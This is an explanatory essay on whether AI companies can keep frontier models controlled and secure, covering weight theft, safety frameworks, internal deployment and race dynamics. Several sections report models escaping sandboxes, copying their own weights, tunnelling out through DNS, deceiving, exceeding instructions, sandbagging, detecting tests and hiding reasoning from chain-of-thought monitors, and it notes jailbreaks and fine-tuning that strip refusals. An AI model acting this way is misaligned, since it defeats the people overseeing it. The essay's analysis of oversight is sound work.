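# Can technology companies be trusted to keep advanced AI under control and out of the wrong hands?

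## What the question means and what a company must keep under control

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A few companies build them, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People use these models to write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help an attacker break into a hospital's network, and a system that works with little supervision can also do things nobody asked it to do. The companies mostly decide for themselves how to guard against both risks. A few jurisdictions have begun to write some safety practices into law, but the American industry still gets "to grade its own homework", as Goldstein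 puts it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*.

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. A model therefore stops counting as a frontier model when better ones are developed, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

### The file that holds the model

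A frontier model is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units connected in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Before training, the network produces nonsense. Training software feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, compares its output with the output it should have given, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. No programmer writes the rules the network ends up following. After training, everything the model can do lies in its weights, which are saved as a computer file. RAND put the size of that file in the terabytes for the largest models of 2024, small enough to fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

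A model's weights are worth stealing because running a copy costs far less than building the model, and whoever copies the file avoids nearly all the expense of building it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and that training produced the weights. A thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent for every thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These prices are for the models of 2024. The thief would also need the architecture, the plan by which the units connect, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

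Customers of a proprietary model never receive its weights, which the developer keeps private. They send requests to the company's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. This gives the company a good deal of control after release. It can filter requests and answers, keep logs, notice and close an account that keeps asking about nerve agents, fix a flaw for every user at once, or switch the model off. These filters, and the refusals that a company trains into the model itself, are called safeguards. If someone steals the weights and runs the model on their own machine, the filters and logs are absent because requests no longer pass through the company's computers. The refusals take a little more work to remove, but further training on harmful examples can undo them.

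Some developers deliberately let anyone download their models' weights. Bengio and colleagues list several benefits of these open-weight models: researchers can study them closely, developers with little money can adapt them to a minority language or a medical practice, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a developer cannot undo the release, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on private disks. Stolen weights would be just as hard to recall. The stolen models would also be more capable on average, and the thief would have no customers or reputation to lose.

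A company also has to guard the techniques behind its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these techniques sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. They are valuable because they make computing power go further. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Techniques are harder to contain than a model's weights, which engineers can isolate on a secured server, because a researcher can accidentally reveal them at a conference.

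### Two ways to fail

Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, treats two dangers as problems of control. Malicious people may get hold of dangerous abilities, and the models themselves may "go rogue". These dangers have different causes and need different defences.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to notice or stop it. Nobody writes the rules inside a network, so developers cannot fully predict what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to collect a coin in a game. The coin always lay in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because its training had not distinguished getting the coin from going to that spot. Such a mistake is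 harmless in a game, but it matters more when the agent has access to important systems, such as a bank's payment system or the cloud computers that run other software.

Bengio and colleagues themselves reserve the phrase "loss of control" for rarer and worse cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that AI systems could not yet cause this. That judgement may be out of date. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that recent advances had made internal models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. The sources are anonymous, and escaping limits in a test is not the same as escaping them permanently.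 But the wider sense of the phrase is better for judging a company, because there is little reason to think a developer that misses small breaches would catch a large one.

The other failure is that someone who should not have a capability gets it, by stealing the weights, deceiving the service or borrowing a login. This can happen even if the model works as intended. If that person then uses the model to do harm, this is usually called misuse.

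Protection against one failure can be useless against the other. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Better security for the model's weights would not have helped, because the agent was OpenAI's own. When people without permission got access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, perfect obedience would only have made the model more useful to them.

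The two failures can also happen together. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model had the chance to copy what the researchers presented as its own weights to new servers, and it did so. Outside the laboratory, a loss of control like this would also leak the model.

### The companies and the models they keep to themselves

Four American companies are the main rivals in December 2026: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). All four have backed calls for stronger safety measures while continuing to launch products, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) put their annualized revenue at $81 billion and about $70 billion respectively, and the value of each company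 at $1.2 trillion or slightly more. Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, Google has long been public, and xAI reached the stock market by merging with the rocket company SpaceX, according to TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese profile of the four firms. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also important, but they have published the weights of many of their models, so those models have no secret file to guard.

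These companies have more advanced models than the public can use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before possibly releasing them. The guide also counts it as internal use when a company runs a public model with extra abilities or weaker safety filters. Much of this use is ordinary work that benefits the company. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" in a post reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Sottiaux added that the productivity gain had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

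Some models may never be released. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, including the research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

Holding a model back keeps it from members of the public who would misuse it, but does much less to prevent loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged this to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that internal use can be more dangerous than public use, because companies use their best models to help build the next ones. A model with hidden faults could corrupt its successor's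 training data, or leave gaps in the isolated test environments meant to hold it. Patel reasons that if a company's monitoring is too weak for a public release, it is too weak for this work. His argument is strong on monitoring but weaker on misuse, since a company that lends a model to a few hundred vetted employees does not face millions of strangers, some of them looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. However, when a public model misbehaves, outsiders notice and the company often repairs it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use removes the pressure to make such repairs, while decisions about internal models shape every later public one.

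### Whose hands are the wrong ones?

Nobody argues that criminals, from amateurs running scams to organised groups that break into computer networks, should have an unguarded frontier model. Foreign states are the most capable thieves, though which states count as hostile depends on where one lives. RAND observes that discussions of commercial companies often leave foreign states out of the list of threats.

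It is harder to say whether rival firms count as the wrong hands. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using fraudulent accounts to hold conversations with Claude on a vast scale. Goldstein takes the case as a warning that a foreign rival might disable the controls on American models. If a rival copies a model's abilities, the result may be a danger to the public or mostly a loss to the company's shareholders, and the company has reason to describe a loss to shareholders as a public danger.

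Insiders already have access, and an employee may sell a secret or use a model for private ends. Carelessness is also a risk. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated leaks through people and weak procedures as highly feasible even for poorly equipped adversaries.

People disagree more sharply about whether their own government counts as the wrong hands. Goldstein describes how the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran. Some people think an elected government should hold such power rather than a private company. Others worry that systems able to analyse vast amounts of data about citizens could be used for surveillance and social control, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues raise.

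The people who run the companies are also a concern. Patel worries about a "crazy concentration of power inside the leading AI company" if the strongest models are kept for internal use. The leaders would not need to steal the weights or trick anyone, because they already hold them lawfully.

Guarding against one of these dangers can make another worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a company may need government help to give its research secrets the strictest protection, so a firm that wants to keep foreign spies out may have to give its own government more access. Withholding a model from the public to keep it from criminals still leaves it in the hands of the company's leaders. People who most fear spies will therefore disagree with people who most fear an overly powerful company about what counts as good protection.

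### Four questions to put to any company

To trust a company with such a system is to rely on it where one cannot watch it. Whether that is reasonable depends on four questions:

1. Does the company know how to control its systems?
2. Does it gain by doing so?
3. Has it kept its word?
4. Can anyone else check?

An excellent record does not offset a doubtful motive, because each question concerns a different way for things to go wrong, and one of them is enough. Staff who sincerely want to be careful still cannot control a model if no method for doing so exists. According to Mills, researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders believe the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models entirely. If the methods existed but using them meant months of delay, control would depend on whether the company was willing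 to accept the delay, and employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

A company's good record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems, because it covers weaker models and times when the company had less to gain from breaking its promises. Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", but that commitment can be tested only when keeping it would require a substantial sacrifice. A clean record may also mean that nobody was in a position to see the failures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public have too little information about internal models to measure their risks, let alone govern them.

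Outside checking comes closest to making up for the rest, since a company that expects exposure has more to gain from caution. But its value depends on what inspectors are allowed to check. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, require companies to describe how they reduce risks and then follow their own plan, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was poor. Inspectors also can't supply a method of control that nobody has found.

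## The companies' case that they understand and manage the risks

In November 2014 Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, wrote in a comment on Edge, a website of essays about science, that the leading AI companies recognised the danger. He said they believed they could control a machine far more intelligent than people and stop a bad one from escaping onto the internet, but that this remained to be seen. A year later Musk and others founded OpenAI to build such machines safely. The companies still hold roughly this belief, but they now publish their rules for testing models and some of the results, so the belief can be compared with evidence.

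### Four reasons to trust the developers

The simplest argument for trusting the companies is that they know these systems best. Even Gallagher, in the highly critical article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, grants that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead, because they had the deepest technical understanding and conventional regulation could not keep pace. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), credits a year of research and deployment with giving the company "greater clarity on how to prioritize and approach categories of risk".

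OpenAI's testing of its new model Astra in the summer of 2026 supports the companies' case. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A regulator who had written that test into law would have learned only that Astra got full marks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

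But developers may not understand their systems well, even if they understand them better than anyone else does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anyone who believes developers' safety claims because of what they know about their models has the same reason to believe these admissions.

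The companies also argue that safety research needs the strongest models, because some problems don't exist in weaker ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* refers to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Models such as Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, but was also better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Researchers could not have measured these abilities with only the older model.

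The argument justifies access to strong models, but not owning them, selling them or building the next one quickly. Outsiders can study a model if its owner gives them access. For example, in November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards.

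Companies that call themselves careful also argue that if somebody is going to build these systems anyway, it had better be them. Gallagher, reporting on Anthropic's decision to weaken its safety policy, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as telling *TIME* that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a national version of this argument for the American government, saying that the United States can't pause because China won't. A leading firm can also influence how other firms behave, and in one policy statement OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on common standards, "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support".

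For this to work, the careful firm must have a lead and be willing to give some of it up. A company a year ahead could stop for six months to fix a fault and still be in front. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, so either would fall behind if it stopped for long. It is also not obvious which of them is the careful one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, thought that neither company was acting responsibly.

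The remaining argument is that customers, insurers and courts punish failure, which gives companies a reason to manage the risks whatever their character. A bank that lets an AI agent into its payment system will change supplier if the agent deletes records and hides the mistake. Insurers can charge more for a risky product or refuse to cover it, and people it injures can sue.

This pressure should work well against failures that are frequent and visible and have an obvious victim, but less well against the disasters that safety policies are meant to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Customers can't learn from a series of such events and take their business elsewhere. A court could ruin the company afterwards, but raising damages beyond everything it owns adds no deterrence. Gallagher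 puts the maximum fine under California's SB 53 at $1 million per violation and argues that it does little to deter companies of this size. Customers can also push companies toward weaker safeguards. OpenAI warned Astra's users that "Extra safety checks can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", and some of them will prefer a product that interrupts them less.

### How a safety framework works

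Companies answer some of these doubts with a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the protections each one triggers. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies share several features, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of oversight. The aim is to decide what counts as too dangerous before a company has a finished product it could make money from, because the decision is harder then.

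OpenAI's framework first identifies the capabilities to watch, which it calls "Tracked Categories." A capability qualifies only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, and the company must be able to measure it. The harm must also be severe, beyond what people could already cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualified in April 2025 were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

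The requirement that a capability be measurable is sensible, but it excluded several abilities that bear directly on loss of control. These include a model's ability to undermine safeguards, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to "sandbag", which means performing differently in a safety test than in real conditions. OpenAI put these abilities in a lesser group, "Research Categories", which has no thresholds. The framework is therefore more precise about what a malicious user might do with a model than about what the model might do unprompted.

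Next, OpenAI sets thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that have no fix because the software's makers don't know about them) across many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and under the 2025 text it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

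The next step is testing. Astra was the first model that OpenAI took through the whole process at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 the company said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Besides the automated tests, experts tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that merely opening a web file let it run commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

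The company then had to show that its protections were adequate against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model doesn't refuse every attempt, OpenAI also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that look for dangerous requests and answers, and it reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

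To see what a model would do unprompted, OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking exercises and deliberately left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. For real use, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. This monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

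Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and on 3 September it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The framework delayed Astra, a valuable product, by several weeks and led OpenAI to hold back some training. But the "halt" was only partial. OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, continued smaller work under tighter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI says it put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting. It wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them, and it was also rewriting the framework that month.

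### Checks before release

A model can do damage before customers use it, so a policy that covers only its release comes too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public, with a safety review between stages. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the protections change from stage to stage.

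During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. It monitors all the reasoning of these models, and a central switch can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Before employees may use a model for ordinary work, it must pass what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation". Employees then give the model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Isolation can't protect much once the model has this access, so OpenAI depends more heavily on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

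An incident on 20 September 2026 tested these layers. An agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

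This can fairly be counted in OpenAI's favour, since another layer caught the failure of the first and the company lost eleven days of work making the repair. The two and a half hours are less reassuring, because a switch that works in 35 seconds is of limited use if people take hours to decide to press it. An agent with more harmful aims than consulting a chatbot could do a lot in that time.

### Who makes the final decision

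At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, gave the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, while the board approved changes to the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 left these decisions to Google's internal governance bodies and did not put any one person in charge.

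The arrangements differ in how easy it is to tell who is responsible for a decision. Anthropic named two officials, whereas a decision made by several councils at Google could leave no one person responsible. OpenAI's advisers can disagree with management, but management can overrule them. None of these policies gives anyone outside the company a veto.

Safety requirements are stricter in other dangerous industries. An aircraft maker or nuclear operator may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and being scored on the results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star"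 and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation would be hard.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without asking for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Such faults matter most when a model works that way, because nobody is there to stop it.

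The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a product at a leading company. It is also evidence against trusting a developer's general skill, because four weeks earlier OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and the next version failed. The company could not count on repeating what it had done right with GPT-6, so each new model needs its own tests.

It is much harder to tell how strict the standard was, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result. One cancelled model shows that a model could fail, but even a standard that was far too low would rule out the worst models. OpenAI could also bear the loss because it had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before. The same decision would be stronger evidence if it came from a company whose rival had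 just overtaken it.

### What a test can tell us about real use

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 look excellent at first sight. The company put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) and counted how often it used passwords or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, which is too close to Mythos 5.2's rate to call a difference.

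Outside testing at least removes the suspicion that a company has judged its own models too leniently, and outside testers have seen worse behavior from other models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts of incidents, not failure rates, so they can't be used to rank the two companies.

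A model may detect that it is being tested, no matter who runs the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

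In a hypothetical example, a model treats 95 of 100 test runs as possible tests and follows the rules in all of them, but breaks the rules in three of the other five. The tester would report a failure rate of 3%, while the rate in those five runs, which may be the ones that most resemble real work, would be 60%. A model that treated every run as a possible test could have a reported failure rate of zero. A low average failure rate alone therefore can't rule out much worse behavior in runs that a model doesn't treat as tests.

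Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for an exercise might break rules it would follow if real people could get hurt. A model may also notice that something could be a test without changing its behaviour. Still, the possibility that it does makes the test a less reliable measure of how the model behaves in real use, and a better score can mean better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

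A company can deal with uncertainty about a model's abilities by assuming the worst. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this or a cautious estimate of the model's full ability. This approach doesn't work for predicting how a model will choose to behave, because a company that assumed the worst would never release anything.

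Testers can also make tests more like real work. Before employees may use a model outside isolation, OpenAI replays records of past jobs in Codex and measures how the model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞. Before releasing its most capable models to the public, the company reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff were using them. Replayed or real work is harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented dilemma is. But ordinary office work seldom gives a model the chance to do something disastrous, so it may reveal little about how the model would act if it had that chance.

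A model's chain of thought might show that it suspected a test and was behaving well for that reason. This check works only as long as the written reasoning accurately reflects what drives the model. eWeek describes Astra as having greater control over what appears in its chain of thought, which makes the check less reliable just as models become capable enough for it to matter.

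## How money, competition and ownership affect a company's caution

When a safety test goes badly, the company has to decide whether to delay or cancel an expensive product. It will weigh what it loses by waiting against what it stands to lose in a disaster. The decision also depends on who has the power to insist on waiting.

### What normally makes a company careful

Car makers have good reasons to fit reliable brakes even if they care only about money. Buyers avoid cars with a bad safety record, injured people sue, and governments penalise makers who break the rules. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies face the same three pressures, but more weakly. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

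Market pressure makes companies more careful only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A hospital that buys an AI system can't judge its safety by inspecting the neural network, and it can't learn from other customers' experience of a disaster that has never happened. The developer may not know how safe the system is either, so an overconfident company can spend too little on precautions without meaning to take a risk.

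Liability works badly when harm is larger than the company can pay for or hard to trace. A general loss of trust in what people read online, for example, has no single culprit to sue. Companies also have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, which economists call a negative externality. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. Askell and colleagues expect AI to cause a lot of this kind of harm. If a court buys faulty software for predicting who will reoffend, for example, the people accused of crimes suffer from its mistakes.

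Regulators need to understand a fast-changing technology in detail, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

Drug companies also gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made an unsafe drug very expensive for its maker. If they are right, competition doesn't have to make an industry reckless, but it can when the reward for speed is large and the penalty for harm is small.

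The reward for speed may be smaller than people assume. A company that arrives second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think latecomers often do better. But in AI, the leader can use its best model to build the next one. OpenAI's Codex team said its private use of Astra brought some plans forward by six months, so being first seems to give a company some advantage.

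### When caution depends on a rival

Companies may all want to slow down and still fail to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues treat such a race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

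Suppose that two companies can each be careful or rush. Let *a* be what a company gains if both are careful, *b* what it gains if it is careful while its rival rushes, *c* what it gains if it rushes while its rival is careful, and *d* what it gains if both rush. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Being careful is then the rational choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

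In an invented example, two rival companies earn 10 each if both are cautious and 4 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the cautious one earns 2. Each company earns 2 more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 4 instead of 10. Trust can't help here, because even a company that is certain its rival will be cautious earns more by rushing.

If customers or a regulator punish a company that rushes past a careful rival, so that *c* falls from 12 to 8, being careful becomes the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Trust now helps because a company no longer does better by rushing when its rival is careful. Askell and colleagues identify five changes that favour cooperation: more trust between companies, a bigger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that rushes alone, and a worse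 result when everyone rushes.

Real companies make this choice many times, which makes cooperation easier because they can build a reputation and retaliate against a rival that cheats. But they can't always see what a rival is doing, and they may disagree about what counts as careful. Close competition also makes cooperation harder, since a small shortcut may be enough to take the lead. OpenAI tried to deal with this in 2018 by promising that if a careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A rival that believed this promise would have had less to fear from OpenAI. But the promise covers a rival that is clearly ahead, and the leading companies are now nearly level.

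### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to work out how much safety competing teams would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

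Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made its own AI more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

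*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. A team with many rivals probably wasn't going to win, so it has little to lose by taking a risk.

The same formulas give the chance of disaster when teams know more. These are the results for *μ* = 1, which means that a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the least capable to the most capable:

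| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row of the table. More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability. The leader then goes just fast enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake, and its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 takes half the possible precautions, while one that is ahead by 0.1 takes a tenth and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

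When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams can avoid. If skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding a team can then even reduce the danger, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak.

OpenAI and Anthropic know roughly how close they are, since anyone can compare their public models. In November 2026 Parekh scored both companies' best models at 174. If the race worked as Armstrong and colleagues describe, this would be close to the worst situation. The percentages aren't forecasts, though, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real companies. Askell and colleagues also point out that companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead instead of racing to a finish line, which would give them more chances to correct a mistake or punish a cheat.

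Another objection is that safety can help a company as well as slow it down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that developers need some safety for their systems to work well in the real world. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled for being deceptive and exceeding its instructions, would have been irritating to work with as well as dangerous. But companies can pay for the kinds of safety that customers notice and still neglect protection against rare disasters. Askell and colleagues' argument holds even if precautions add some speed, as long as the company could gain more speed by spending the same money on something else.

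### What a delay is worth

The following example uses invented numbers. A company is competing for a prize worth $500 billion and is deciding whether to delay its next model for more safety work. The delay would reduce its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which would lower its expected winnings by $25 billion (5% of $500 billion). It would also reduce the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points.

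The company is worth $900 billion, and that is the most it can lose. Avoiding a 2% chance of losing it is worth $18 billion. That is less than the $25 billion the delay would cost, so a company that cares only about its own money goes ahead without delaying.

For society the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so a delay that makes it 2 percentage points less likely is worth $200 billion, eight times the $25 billion it costs the company. Society may not lose that $25 billion, because a rival could win the prize instead. But if that rival were more reckless, the delay might reduce the danger by less than 2 points or even increase it.

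Heavier damages wouldn't change the company's decision, since it can't pay more than the $900 billion it has, but compulsory insurance could. Suppose the company had to insure itself for another $400 billion, and the insurer charged according to the risk. The delay would then also save it 2% of $400 billion, or $8 billion, in premiums. Added to the original $18 billion, that makes $26 billion, just enough to justify waiting. However, Askell and colleagues warn that the worst harms may be too large for any insurer to cover.

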